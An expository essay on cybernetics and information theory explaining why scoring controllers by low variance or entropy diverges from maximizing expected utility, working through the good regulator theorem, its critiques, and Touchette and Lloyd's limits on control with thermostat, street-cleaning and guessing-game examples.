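# When minimizing outcome variance diverges from achieving good outcomes

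## What does it mean to reward predictability instead of success?

A controller is anything that chooses actions to influence an outcome, such as a thermostat, an autopilot, a trading program or, on some accounts, a brain. People who design or study controllers can score them by how good the outcomes are or by how predictable they are. The reasoning behind scoring predictability is that a controller that keeps outcomes steady must be coping with whatever disturbs them. The two scores agree for most well-designed machines, but they diverge when a bad outcome is the easiest one to guarantee.

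If we score thermostats only by how narrow a range of temperatures they produce, one that almost always holds a room at 350°F gets a nearly perfect score, even though that is far too hot for a room. Harwood (2024) retells this example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, taking it from Daniel Scholten's primer on the theorem, which belongs to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

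In the example, the weather is a disturbance that varies at random. The controller observes the disturbance and picks an action according to a rule called its policy. The disturbance and the action together determine the outcome, which is the temperature of the room. The policy cannot change the weather, but it changes how likely each room temperature is, and a score turns that probability distribution into a single number.

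As Richard Kennaway objected in the discussion of Harwood's post, real thermostats measure the room's temperature, not the weather, so they contain a feedback loop that this one-step picture leaves out. The omission matters for theorems about what information a controller needs, but much less for scoring, because a feedback controller also produces a distribution of temperatures.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) begins by defining regulation in terms of a goal. Of all the events that could happen at an airport, the good ones form the goal set. In a second example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light all vary, and the goal set contains the events in which the shot hits the bird. On this definition, a controller regulates well only if the outcome lands in the goal set whatever the disturbance.

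### The scores

Expected utility measures success directly. Somebody gives each outcome z a number u(z) for how good it is, and the score is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

E[u] = Σ p(z) u(z)

If a comfortable room is worth 10 and a hot one 0, a thermostat that keeps the room comfortable four days in five and leaves it hot on the fifth has an expected utility of 8.

Variance needs outcomes on a numerical scale. Find the mean μ, take each outcome's distance from μ, square it, and average:

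Var(Z) = Σ p(z) (z − μ)²

Entropy needs only outcomes that one can tell apart. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced it as a measure of how uncertain we are about what will happen:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy H is the average number of bits needed to identify which outcome occurred. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and with n possible outcomes it has a maximum of log₂ n bits, reached when all are equally likely.

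The surprise of a single observation is −log₂ q(z), where q(z) is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. An event the model rated at one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one it rated at one in a thousand carries about 10 bits. When the model's probabilities are correct, average surprise equals entropy.

Neither variance nor entropy includes u or any substitute for it. Adding a constant c to every outcome also shifts the mean by c, so distances from the mean don't change and Var(Z + c) = Var(Z). A one-degree wobble around 350°F therefore has the same variance as a one-degree wobble around 70°F. Entropy discards even more information, because its formula uses only the list of probabilities. Swapping the labels "comfortable" and "scorching" doesn't change that list, and, as Shannon noted, permuting the probabilities leaves H unchanged.

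Surprise is a more complicated case because it depends on where the model comes from. Another reading of 350°F in the 350°F room is hardly surprising under a model fitted to past readings from that room, but every such reading is very surprising under a model fixed in advance to favour 70°F.

The entropy score can even get worse while the room gets better. Suppose a room is hot on 60% of days and comfortable on the other 40%, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. An adjustment that makes it comfortable half the time raises the entropy to 1 bit, while one that makes it hot on 90% of days lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. Shifting probability towards the more common of two outcomes always lowers entropy, whether or not people wanted that outcome.

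Conant and Ashby list two criteria for success besides the goal set: a small root-mean-square on a numerical scale and a small entropy. They adopt entropy because it also covers outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. They add that the two measures tend to behave alike on a numerical scale, and both are zero when the outcome is completely constant, though a mathematician could devise examples where they are independent.

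That last equivalence holds if one measures deviations from the outcome's own mean rather than from a target. A room that stays at 350°F has zero variance, but its root-mean-square error relative to a desired 70°F is 280 degrees.

### What variance leaves out

On a numerical scale the gap between steadiness and success has an exact size. Let t be the set point, the value at which the controlled quantity is meant to stay. Split each error in two, Z − t = (Z − μ) + (μ − t), then square it and average. The cross term disappears because Z − μ averages to zero, which leaves

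E[(Z − t)²] = Var(Z) + (μ − t)²

Mean squared error equals variance plus squared bias, where bias is the distance from the average outcome to the set point. Minimizing only the variance leaves out the squared bias.

Harwood's later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), extends the theorem to controllers with imperfect information. A commenter objected that minimizing entropy favours a narrow distribution without specifying where its mean should be. Harwood answered that spread matters too. A thermostat could average 25°C by drawing temperatures evenly from −25°C to 75°C, and a narrower distribution around 25°C would be better. The commenter replied that a worse thermostat could produce an equally narrow distribution around 40°C. Here are their thermostats and Scholten's (350°F is about 177°C), all with a set point of 25°C.

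| Thermostat | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −25°C to 75°C, evenly | 833 | 0 | 833 |
| Always 40°C | 0 | 225 | 225 |
| Always 177°C | 0 | about 23,000 | about 23,000 |
| Around 25°C, standard deviation 1°C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Variance ranks the 40°C room and the oven joint first, ahead of the only thermostat worth buying. So the commenter is right about the criterion. But Harwood has a point as well, since the room stuck at 40°C has a much smaller mean squared error than the erratic one whose average is perfect. Spread is part of the error and deserves its place in the score. The trouble comes from letting it be the whole score. (Someone averse to risk may want to count spread for reasons of their own, which is a separate matter.)

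### Variance and entropy can disagree

Variance and entropy are nearly the same idea for a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. Shannon calculates its entropy as log(σ√(2πe)), where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The two measures therefore rise and fall together, so anyone who assumes Gaussian noise can switch between them without changing how any two controllers rank.

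Minimizing entropy and minimizing variance can lead to different choices. A fair coin that pays 0 or 100 has an entropy of 1 bit and a variance of 2500. A uniform draw from the whole numbers 1 to 8 has an entropy of 3 bits and a variance of 5.25. A controller that minimizes entropy would choose the coin, while one that minimizes variance would choose the draw. Entropy depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on how far apart they are, so replacing the 100 with a million would leave the coin's entropy at 1 bit.

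Small variance limits entropy, because the Gaussian has the most entropy of any continuous distribution with a given standard deviation. But a distribution can have little entropy and still have enormous variance, as when it consists of two narrow spikes far apart. A controller with a low-entropy policy may therefore swing between two extremes.

Continuous entropy also depends on the units of measurement. Recording temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius stretches the scale by a factor of 1.8 and adds log₂ 1.8, about 0.85 bits, to the entropy of every policy. Because the increase is the same for every policy, it does not change their ranking. A nonlinear change of scale, such as taking the logarithm, adds an amount that varies with the distribution, so it can change the ranking. Discrete entropy does not have this problem, and the rest of the argument uses a finite list of outcomes.

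### What entropy leaves out

Mean squared error is the sum of the variance and the squared distance between the mean outcome and the target. Expected utility can be split in a similar way, with entropy in place of variance.

Start with a fixed target distribution q, which gives high probability to the outcomes somebody wants. The cross-entropy of a policy is the average surprise of its outcomes under q. If p is the distribution that the policy really produces, then adding and subtracting log₂ p(z) inside the sum gives

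−Σ p(z) log₂ q(z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z) + Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z)/q(z)]

or, in words, cross-entropy = entropy + divergence from the target. The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy, the average number of bits a chosen code needs to describe the world. Its example is a builder with a pile of lumber. If the code describes worlds containing a finished house in few bits and worlds containing loose lumber in many, building the house shortens the description.

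The proof takes three lines. Given any utility function u on a finite set of outcomes, define the target as q(z) = 2^u(z) / K, where K is the sum of 2^u(z) over all outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to one. The surprise of outcome z under this target is log₂ K − u(z). Averaging over the outcomes of a policy gives

cross-entropy = log₂ K − E[u]

Since K is the same for every policy, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy is the one with the highest expected utility. But if there are infinitely many outcomes of ever greater utility, K can be infinite, and then no such target exists.

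Putting the two equations together,

E[u] = log₂ K − entropy − divergence from the target

Minimizing entropy alone drops the last term, and the last term is the only place where the goal enters.

Suppose a room can be cold, comfortable or hot, with target probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. These correspond to utilities of 0 for cold and hot, and log₂ 18, or about 4.17, for comfortable.

| Thermostat (cold, comfortable, hot) | Entropy | Divergence | Cross-entropy | Expected utility |
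|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hot (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 4.322 | 4.322 | 0 |
| Mostly comfortable (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.922 | 0.064 | 0.986 | 3.34 |
| Identical to the target (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | 0.569 | 0 | 0.569 | 3.75 |
| Always comfortable (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 4.17 |

The thermostat that is always hot scores better on entropy than the one that is mostly comfortable (0 bits against 0.92), but much worse on cross-entropy (4.32 against 0.99). Entropy also gives the same score to "always hot" and "always comfortable", the worst and best rows in the table.

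The word "target" can mislead, because the best thermostat puts all its probability on the outcome the target distribution favours most, rather than reproducing the distribution. It beats an exact match because its entropy is lower. The entropy term therefore affects which thermostat is best, and minimizing divergence alone would also be a mistake, though a milder one.

Harwood describes entropy reduction as one component of utility maximization, often necessary for reaching a goal but never sufficient. It is clearly right that low entropy is not sufficient, but calling its reduction a component that is often necessary needs some care, because entropy and divergence do not move independently. Suppose eight whole-degree temperatures, 66°F to 73°F, are equally good. A thermostat that wanders evenly among all eight has 3 bits of entropy, and one that stays at 70°F has none. Their expected utilities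 are equal because the steady thermostat has 3 more bits of divergence, which offset its lower entropy.

If k outcomes are good and a controller always reaches one of them, the entropy of its outcomes cannot exceed log₂ k. This limit is strict for a narrow goal but rules out little for a broad one. A controller can meet the limit and still hold the room at a temperature outside the goal set.

Wentworth also has a construction that makes the entropy term look rather arbitrary. Suppose a controller can set a result by flipping a coin or rolling a die. If only the result counts as the outcome, the coin gives less entropy. Now suppose the coin flip and the die roll both happen every time and both count as part of the outcome, and the controller only chooses which one to copy into the result. The total entropy is then the same for either choice. If the target is indifferent to the added variables,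 the ranking of the two policies by expected utility does not change, but the whole difference between them is now in the divergence term, which a controller that minimizes entropy ignores.

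## Why can a controller that does nothing count as a good regulator?

The good regulator theorem, published by Conant and Ashby in 1970, is the best-known result about controllers scored by entropy. Conant and Ashby call a controller a "regulator", and people mostly cite the theorem for the claim that a regulator can't be good unless it models whatever it regulates. In 2024, Harwood put the number of citations at over 1,700.

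Conant and Ashby measure success by how low the outcome's entropy is, so the goal set they start from plays no part in their proof. A controller that does nothing therefore counts as a good regulator whenever doing nothing makes the outcome certain.

### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem, S is the state of whatever the controller does not choose, R is the controller's action, and Z is the outcome. At an airport, S would include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, while R would be what happens in the control tower. The outcome is a fixed function of the action and the state, Z = ψ(R, S). Each state has a known probability p(S), and a policy p(R|S) gives the probability of each action in each state. The proof assumes that the controller sees S exactly.

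In the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), a critic of the theorem gave an example that also helps to explain it. The critic imagined a place where the streets tend to fill with garbage. To put numbers on this, suppose that each day a town is in one of two states. In state s1, which has probability 0.8, sending out the cleaning crew produces clean streets. In state s2, which has probability 0.2, the crew fails, perhaps because the dump is closed. If the crew stays home, the streets are full of garbage in either state.

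Most of the proof is a lemma showing that a policy with the lowest possible entropy never produces two different outcomes Z from the same state S, so S determines Z.

To see why, suppose the opposite. In some state s the policy sometimes takes action r1, which leads to outcome z1, and sometimes r2, which leads to a different outcome z2. Let a and b be the total probabilities of z1 and z2 over all states, labelled so that b is at least as large as a. Now take r2 slightly more often in state s and r1 slightly less often, which moves a small probability Δ from z1 to z2. Nothing else changes, and the entropy changes at the rate

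dH/dΔ = log₂ [(a − Δ) / (b + Δ)]

This is negative for any Δ above zero, because the numerator is then smaller than the denominator. The entropy falls, so the original policy did not have the lowest entropy.

Suppose the town's cleaning department flips a fair coin on s1 days to decide whether to send the crew. The streets are then clean on 40% of all days, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. Either consistent policy lowers the entropy, as the lemma requires, to 0.72 bits if the department always sends the crew and to 0 if it never does. But the small step in the proof adds probability to whichever outcome is already more common, which here is garbage. A department that reduced entropy by such steps would end up always sending the crew only if it began by sending it on more than 62.5% of s1 days, because only then are clean streets more common than garbage.

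By the lemma, an optimal policy may choose at random between two actions in the same state only if both lead to the same outcome. Dropping one of them therefore doesn't change the distribution of Z. Doing this in every state leaves a policy with no randomness, which Conant and Ashby call the simplest optimal regulator. "Simplest" here means only that it contains no unnecessary randomness. Their theorem is that such a regulator's actions are related to the states by a function h: S → R.

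To shorten the proof, they also assume that all the lowest-entropy policies produce the same distribution of outcomes. They write that allowing for several distributions would merely complicate matters. That is true of the proof, and Harwood's later generalization does without the assumption, but it is less true of what the theorem means. If the crew never failed, "always clean" and "always garbage" would both have zero entropy, so the assumption would exclude a case in which the best and worst possible outcomes tie.

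### Why idling wins

Conant and Ashby point out that their theorem limits the search for the best regulator to mappings from states to actions. With two states and two actions, there are only four such mappings.

| Action in s1 (80% of days) | Action in s2 (20% of days) | Chance of clean streets | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send crew | Send crew | 80% | 0.72 |
| Send crew | Stay home | 80% | 0.72 |
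| Stay home | Stay home | 0% | 0 |
| Stay home | Send crew | 0% | 0 |

The two policies that never produce a clean street are the good regulators. The example does not need hidden randomness to explain why cleaning sometimes fails. The critic had worried that it did, which the theorem does not allow. The town meets every assumption in the 1970 proof because the department sees which state it is in, the state and the action determine the outcome, and the distribution with the lowest entropy is unique.

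No action prevents garbage in s2, so there will be garbage on at least a fifth of all days. The department can make the outcome certain only by having garbage on the other days too, so the garbage it can't prevent becomes a reason to allow garbage it could prevent. Wentworth notes that, more generally, when a controller minimizes entropy, its choice after one observation can affect which choice is best after another. This doesn't happen here if the controller maximizes expected utility. If clean streets are better, sending the crew is best in s1, whatever happens in s2.

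A more reliable crew does not change the ranking. If the crew failed on one day in a thousand, always sending it would give an entropy of about 0.011 bits, compared with zero for keeping it at home. The difference is tiny, but an optimizer still picks the policy with the lower entropy. The two policies would tie only if the crew never failed.

The department in the last row of the table sends its crew out only on days when cleaning cannot work. Like the department that never sends its crew out, it has zero entropy and no randomness, so it also counts as a good regulator under the theorem.

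The original goal-set definition doesn't rank these policies properly either. It requires the outcome to be in the goal set whatever the disturbance, and in s2 no policy guarantees that. By that standard, none of the four regulates the streets, and a department that succeeds on 80% of days is no better than one that never succeeds. That was a good reason to want a graded measure. The probability that the outcome is in the goal set would have worked, and it equals expected utility when outcomes in the set are worth 1 and all others 0.

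Conant and Ashby also use entropy to judge feedback. They distinguish cause-controlled regulation, which responds to a disturbance directly, from error-controlled regulation, which responds only after the outcome has begun to go wrong. A cow uses both to keep its blood warm. Under error control, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat after the blood temperature falls. Under cause control, its skin detects a stream of ice-cold air and its body produces heat before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it always leaves some variation in the outcome, so the entropy can never reach zero. By the same measure, though, a carcass kept at a constant temperature in a cold store scores better than any cow that relies on feedback.

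### What counts as a model

Idling also shows how weak the theorem's definition of a "model" is. The regulator's action only has to be a function of the system's state. Staying at home in every state is a constant function, so a department that never observes the town still counts as a model of it. Harwood does not think it sensible to call such a regulator a model. Wentworth gives a different kind of example, a controller that copies its input to its output. It would count as a model of a system of any complexity, because the proof assumes that it is given the system's state.

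*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (Moss, 2022) traces the problem to the definition of isomorphism. In mathematics, either of two isomorphic structures can be converted into the other without losing anything. Conant and Ashby require only that one mapping can be calculated from the other, f(x) = h(g(x)). A constant can be calculated from anything, so by this definition it is isomorphic to everything. The relation is not symmetric (Moss mistakenly says that it is not transitive). Someone who knows the state of the town can work out that the crew is at home, but can't learn anything about the state from seeing the crew at home.

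Moss concludes that the theorem is correct but trivial, and that the claim drawn from it, that acting optimally requires a model of the system, is false. If the state doesn't affect the outcome, the best action doesn't depend on the state, so nobody could infer the state by watching the controller. This seems right about models, but the post's reconstruction of the theorem obscures the problem with goals. Moss gives each state its own set of good actions and treats low entropy as one way of choosing that set. But entropy is a property of the whole distribution of outcomes. Within a single state, each action leads to one definite outcome, which has zero entropy, so every action would qualify as good. Treating the states separately also loses the link between s1 and s2 that makes idling optimal.

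Researchers still build on the theorem's claim about models. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) recasts the claim for learning systems that might use a compressed representation of their surroundings, and discusses one-to-one mappings between regulator and system. The 1970 proof establishes only a weaker kind of mapping, which can send many or all states to the same action. In the town, the only optimal regulator with a one-to-one mapping is the department that sends its crew out on exactly the wrong days. Its streets would never be clean, even though an observer could infer the town's state perfectly from the department's actions.

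### What did "good" mean?

The critic objected partly to how Conant and Ashby present their theorem. They introduce regulators as things that ensure good events, but the theorem they prove is about regulators that ensure predictable ones. The critic called this a motte and bailey, meaning that an author proves a modest claim and takes credit for a bold one. In the critic's example, a controller does nothing while the streets fill with trash, and it still counts as a good regulator under the theorem because the outcome is predictable.

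One reply in the same discussion was that "good regulator" means good at keeping the output regular. On this reading the paper was not deceptive, because it openly defines successful regulation as minimal entropy and never equates low entropy with high utility. In the discussion of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Kennaway objected that people would not use the word "regulation" for a narrow distribution with no stated centre. Harwood similarly replied that old cybernetics papers used the word loosely and that the controller does at least restrict the range of outcomes. He also suggested that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might have been a better name.

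The reply about regularity fits the definition and defends the theorem, but it does not defend the corollary that Conant and Ashby draw about the living brain "as a regulator for survival". Survival is a goal set, and death is a very predictable condition, so a low entropy score alone can't show that a brain is keeping its owner alive. They also compare the brain to the heart. Engineers can measure how efficiently a heart works because they know what a pump ought to do, and the theorem was meant to help supply similar standards for the brain. But a standard that a passive policy can meet perfectly is a poor measure of efficiency.

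Kennaway also asked for a practical example of a system that the theorem describes. He noted that a room thermostat holds the temperature at whatever value the user has set, without modelling or learning anything. Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model and that he could not think of an example that would meet all of Kennaway's objections. He was interested in agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, rather than in designing better thermostats. That is a fair reason to study the theorem, but Kennaway's example shows that the theorem leaves out the value the user sets.

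The town tests Harwood's view that low entropy is necessary or at least desirable, though not sufficient. The two policies that clean the streets each have an entropy of 0.72 bits, while the minimum is zero, so requiring the minimum would rule out the only two policies worth having. Minimal entropy is necessary when the goal is a single outcome that the controller can guarantee, because every fully successful policy then has zero entropy. In the town, s2 makes that guarantee impossible.

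More recent work has changed the measure of predictability without adding a goal. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that the original theorem holds only in limited settings, and replaces entropy with algorithmic complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that prints the output. A regulator is good by this measure if it reduces that complexity. But a program that prints a log with "garbage" for every day is about as short as one that prints "clean" for every day, so the measure doesn't distinguish a clean town from a filthy one either.

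### Writing the goal into the entropy

Wentworth's more mathematical answer to the critic was that the theorem places few limits on which variable's entropy the controller minimizes, so one can choose a variable that already includes the goal.

His construction starts with a utility U that has an upper limit. Subtracting a large enough constant from every utility makes them all zero or negative without changing which policy is best. The construction then adds −U bits of random noise to each outcome with utility U, so worse outcomes get more noise. An outcome with utility −3 gets three fair coin flips. One with utility −3.5 gets three fair flips and a flip of a biased coin whose entropy is half a bit. The flips become part of the outcome Z, so a controller designed to keep Z predictable will tend to avoid bad outcomes.

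Wentworth described minimizing the entropy of this new Z as equivalent to maximizing expected utility. To check, write the joint entropy of Z and U in two ways, using the chain rule:

H(Z) + H(U|Z) = H(U) + H(Z|U)

Here H(Z|U) is the average entropy that Z still has once U is known, which by construction is the average number of attached bits, E[−U]. The difference H(U) − H(U|Z) is the mutual information I(U;Z), the number of bits that Z reveals about U. Rearranging gives

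H(Z) = E[−U] + I(U;Z)

We want to minimize the first term. The extra second term varies from policy to policy, so the equivalence is not exact.

In the town, suppose clean streets have utility 0 and streets with garbage have utility −k, so garbage comes with k random bits. The new outcome consists of the condition of the streets and any random bits, so it determines the utility U. Its entropy is 0.2k + 0.72 bits if the controller always sends the crew and k bits if it does nothing.

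| Random bits attached to garbage | Entropy if the crew always goes | Entropy if it stays home | Policy with less entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0 | Stay home |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | Stay home |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1 | Send crew |
| 10 | 2.72 | 10 | Send crew |

With half a bit attached, idling still wins, even though the utilities already favour clean streets. The ranking changes at about 0.9 bits.

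Scaling up the utilities makes the error as small as one likes. If U has m possible values, the mutual information is at most log₂ m bits, however large those values are. Multiplying every utility by k multiplies the first term by k but doesn't change this limit. The lowest-entropy policy then falls short of the best expected utility, on the original scale, by at most (log₂ m)/k. With two utility levels and k = 100, the loss is at most 0.01 units. So Wentworth's claim is right for practical purposes if the scale is large enough.

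Another participant worked out a correction that makes the equivalence exact. Rare outcomes already add surprise, so they should come with fewer coin flips, by an amount that involves the logarithm of the outcome's probability. But that probability depends on the policy, so the designer can no longer fix the number of flips for each outcome in advance, which the participant admitted was a bit weird. Cross-entropy with a fixed target distribution avoids this problem because it measures surprise with probabilities that don't change with the policy.

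The critic accepted that the construction should work once one drops the assumptions that the controller sees everything and that the state and action fix the outcome. Wentworth agreed that the 1970 proof does not cover it, since the coin flips are randomness that the controller doesn't see when it acts. (Harwood's generalization allows for randomness of this kind.)

The recoding shows that almost any bounded goal can be expressed as minimizing entropy, but it doesn't show that predictable streets are well regulated. Someone has to decide to attach the random bits to garbage, and that decision is the utility function. If the bits were attached to clean streets instead, the same procedure would keep the town dirty.

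### The theorem with expected utility

Wentworth lists two problems with the original theorem, its notion of a model and its assumption of perfect knowledge. He treats its entropy score as a less familiar choice, not as a third problem. The critic thought the score was a significant problem, and the town example suggests that the critic was right. Wentworth's version solves this problem anyway, because it uses utility directly instead of entropy.

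In this version the controller sees an observation X, which may reveal only part of the state S. A policy gives the probability of each action after each observation, and its expected utility is

E[u(Z)] = Σₓ P(x) Σ u(z) P(z|r,s) P(r|x) P(s|x)

where the inner sum runs over actions, states and outcomes. Each observation has its own term, so the controller can find the best action for each one separately. The observation bears on that choice only through P(s|x), the posterior, which is the probability of each state given what the controller has seen. Two observations with the same posterior pose the same problem, and treating them differently would be unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal controller therefore behaves as if it first calculated the posterior and then threw the observation away.

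Suppose clean streets are worth 1, garbage is worth 0, and the crew works for free. Sending the crew out has an expected utility equal to the probability of s1, and keeping it home has an expected utility of zero. The department should keep the crew home only if it is sure the crew will fail, and even then sending it out does no harm. If the crew costs c, the department should send it out when the probability of s1 is greater than c. Doing nothing can still be optimal, but only when cleaning isn't worth the expense.

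The new score alone does not fix the claim about models. If the crew costs nothing, sending it out every day without looking is also optimal, and that policy is as constant as idling. Even when the best policy depends on the posterior, the theorem covers only the controller's inputs and outputs, so a lookup table that gave the right actions would satisfy it without calculating anything.

Wentworth adds a further result, in which information arrives in two rounds. The controller sees X, stores some summary M of it, later sees Y, and only then acts. Y determines the "game", which is how the controller's action and the system's state combine to produce an outcome. M must contain enough information for optimal play in every game, and as little as possible beyond that.

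In the town example, suppose an official reads a long report in the evening and leaves a note for the morning shift. In the morning the shift learns the price of sending out the crew, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and decides whether to send it using only the note and the price. If one report implies an 80% chance of s1 and another implies 60%, the notes must differ, because at a price of 0.7 the crew should go out in the first case and stay home in the second. If two different reports both imply 60%, the notes must be the same, because any difference would be information the shift can't use. The shortest adequate note is therefore the probability of s1, in whatever code the official chooses.

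Wentworth's general proof follows the same two steps. Observations with the same posterior have the same best strategy, so a minimal summary does not distinguish between them. The proof also assumes the games are varied enough that any two different posteriors have different best actions in at least one game, so observations with different posteriors need different summaries. M therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior, which makes it a model in a much fuller sense than a mapping from states to actions.

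Four conditions produce that result: decisions that maximize expected utility, information that arrives in stages, a penalty for storing it, and a sufficiently varied set of later games. The first condition matters in the town because, if the morning shift were scored only on the entropy of the streets' condition, the official could leave a blank note every evening. Keeping the crew at home guarantees garbage on the streets, whatever the report contained and whatever the crew would have cost.

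## How much of a predictable outcome is the controller's own doing?

If the town had no cleaning department, its streets would fill with garbage as reliably as they do when the department keeps its crew at home. Streets full of garbage are an attractor, a state that the system tends towards from many starting points if nobody intervenes. The bottom of a bowl is also an attractor, because a marble released anywhere in the bowl ends up there. Someone who recorded only where the marble started and finished over many releases would see a wide range of positions shrink to a point, and might conclude that something had steered it there.

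Low entropy in the outcome is weak evidence of control. The evidence is stronger if the controller did better than it could have done without observing the system.

### Blind and sighted policies

A blind policy chooses its action R without any information about the state S, for example by always taking the same action or by tossing a coin. Under a sighted policy, R depends on S. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. A hand brake is open-loop.

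Mutual information measures how sighted a policy is:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

H(S|R) is the entropy left in the state once the action is known. Under a blind policy, the action reveals nothing about the state, so the mutual information is zero. If the action identifies the state exactly, the mutual information is H(S).

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much entropy a controller can remove with a given amount of information. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a fuller statement and a new proof. With Z as the outcome, the limit is

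H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S;R)

The left side is the entropy reduction, and B is the largest reduction any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. If a controller removes more than B bits of entropy, the mutual information between its actions and the state must be at least as large as the excess.

Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones both make the sound at the eardrum less variable. Earplugs do this blindly, without registering anything about the noise outside. The headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy that cancels it, which takes a lot of information about that sound. They can also let voices through or play music, both of which add entropy at the eardrum. Perfect earplugs would make the sound there more predictable, but they would also block a fire alarm.

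The proof is short. Consider only the occasions on which the controller took some particular action r. On those occasions the states have the distribution p(s|r), and the outcomes are exactly what a blind policy that always took r would produce from that distribution. So the reduction on those occasions is at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives

H(S|R) − H(Z|R) ≤ B

Knowing the action can't raise the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Z) is at least H(Z|R), and we can replace H(Z|R) with H(Z). Adding I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R) to both sides gives the theorem.

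### A guessing game

*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, applies it to a game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings, all equally likely, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the secret string. The player wants to minimize the output's entropy.

A blind player can do no better than to enter a fixed string other than 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 if the secret is 00000 or 11111, which happens one time in 16. It is never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings comes up one time in 32. The output's entropy is therefore 4.94 bits, barely less than the secret's 5 bits. A player who can see the first few bits of the secret copies them and fills in the rest with ones.

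| Bits seen | Output entropy | Entropy reduction | Information the theorem can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | none |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | none |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | none |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | none |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column subtracts B, which is 1 bit in this game. For any fixed guess, at most two secrets lead to the same output, so a blind player can erase at most the one bit that distinguishes them. A guess of 11111 erases that whole bit if the secret is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111 and is never anything else.

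The bound is correct but often weak. A player who sees four bits has 4 bits of mutual information, but the theorem gives a bound of only 1.17 bits. An observer who can change the starting distribution can get a stronger bound. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always guesses right, the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, and the bound rises to 3 bits.

It matters that B covers every starting distribution, because one bit of information can make a difference of more than one bit between two players who start from the same distribution. In a harsher version of the game, a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be either of two of those strings. A player who can see which one it is always guesses right and reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind player guesses wrong half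 the time, which raises the entropy to 3.48 bits.

Touchette and Lloyd summarize their result as a limit of one extra bit of entropy reduction per bit of information. The harsher game shows that this limit holds only relative to B, which is zero in that game. A blind player achieves that zero when the secret is always the same string and the player happens to enter it.

### What the blind maximum includes

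Suppose the computer outputs 00000 whatever the secret is and whatever the player enters. Then B is 5 bits, which is all the entropy there is to remove, so no performance could show that the player had seen anything. The town has the same problem, because keeping the crew at home makes garbage certain, whatever the probabilities of the town's two states were beforehand. B is therefore 1 bit, the most entropy two states can have, and the theorem can never be used to show that the department looked at the town.

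*Proof Explained* also describes a system that stays in its current state unless the controller takes one particular action, which sends every state to the same outcome. The guide treats the resulting reduction in entropy as a property of the environment. That seems to understate the controller's role, since entropy would not have fallen if nobody had taken the action. B measures the reduction a controller can achieve without observing the state, which may be far more than the reduction that happens without a controller.

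Steadiness is much better evidence of sight when the system is unstable. Touchette and Lloyd simulated control of the logistic map,

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

whose values jump about chaotically for many settings of r. When r is 3.7825, the system would stay at about 0.7355 if somebody placed it there exactly, but small errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. Their controller measures x and, when x comes near that point, adjusts r slightly to push it back. Adjusting r blindly only lets the errors grow, so B is negative, at roughly −0.59 bits per step. The controller therefore needs at least 0.59 bits of information per step just to stop the entropy from rising.

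By the same calculation, a controller that measures x to within 0.001 can't confine it to an interval much narrower than 0.0015. Touchette and Lloyd ran about 10,000 trajectories at several settings, and the intervals they found were all wider than the limit, most of them only slightly. In a sample run, the chaos returned as soon as they switched the controller off, so the controller had been keeping the system still, rather than an attractor.

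### A controller that is always wrong

A controller can use all the information it has and still do no good, as Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example happens to show. The system is a single bit, which the controller can leave alone or flip. Flipping it blindly never lowers its entropy. A controller that sees the bit can flip it only when it is 1, so the bit always ends up as 0.

Touchette and Lloyd then give the controller a sensor that misreads the bit with probability e, so the final bit is 1 with probability e. Suppose the bit starts as a fair coin toss. With a perfect sensor, the controller removes 1 bit of entropy. With a 10% error rate, it removes 0.53 bits, and the final bit is 0 nine times out of ten. With a sensor that is always wrong, it again removes the full bit, but the final bit is always 1.

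Touchette and Lloyd correctly count the always-wrong controller as optimal by their measure. A reading that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, and the controller uses all of that information to reduce entropy. But if the goal was 0, it fails every time, yet scores higher than the controller that succeeds nine times out of ten.

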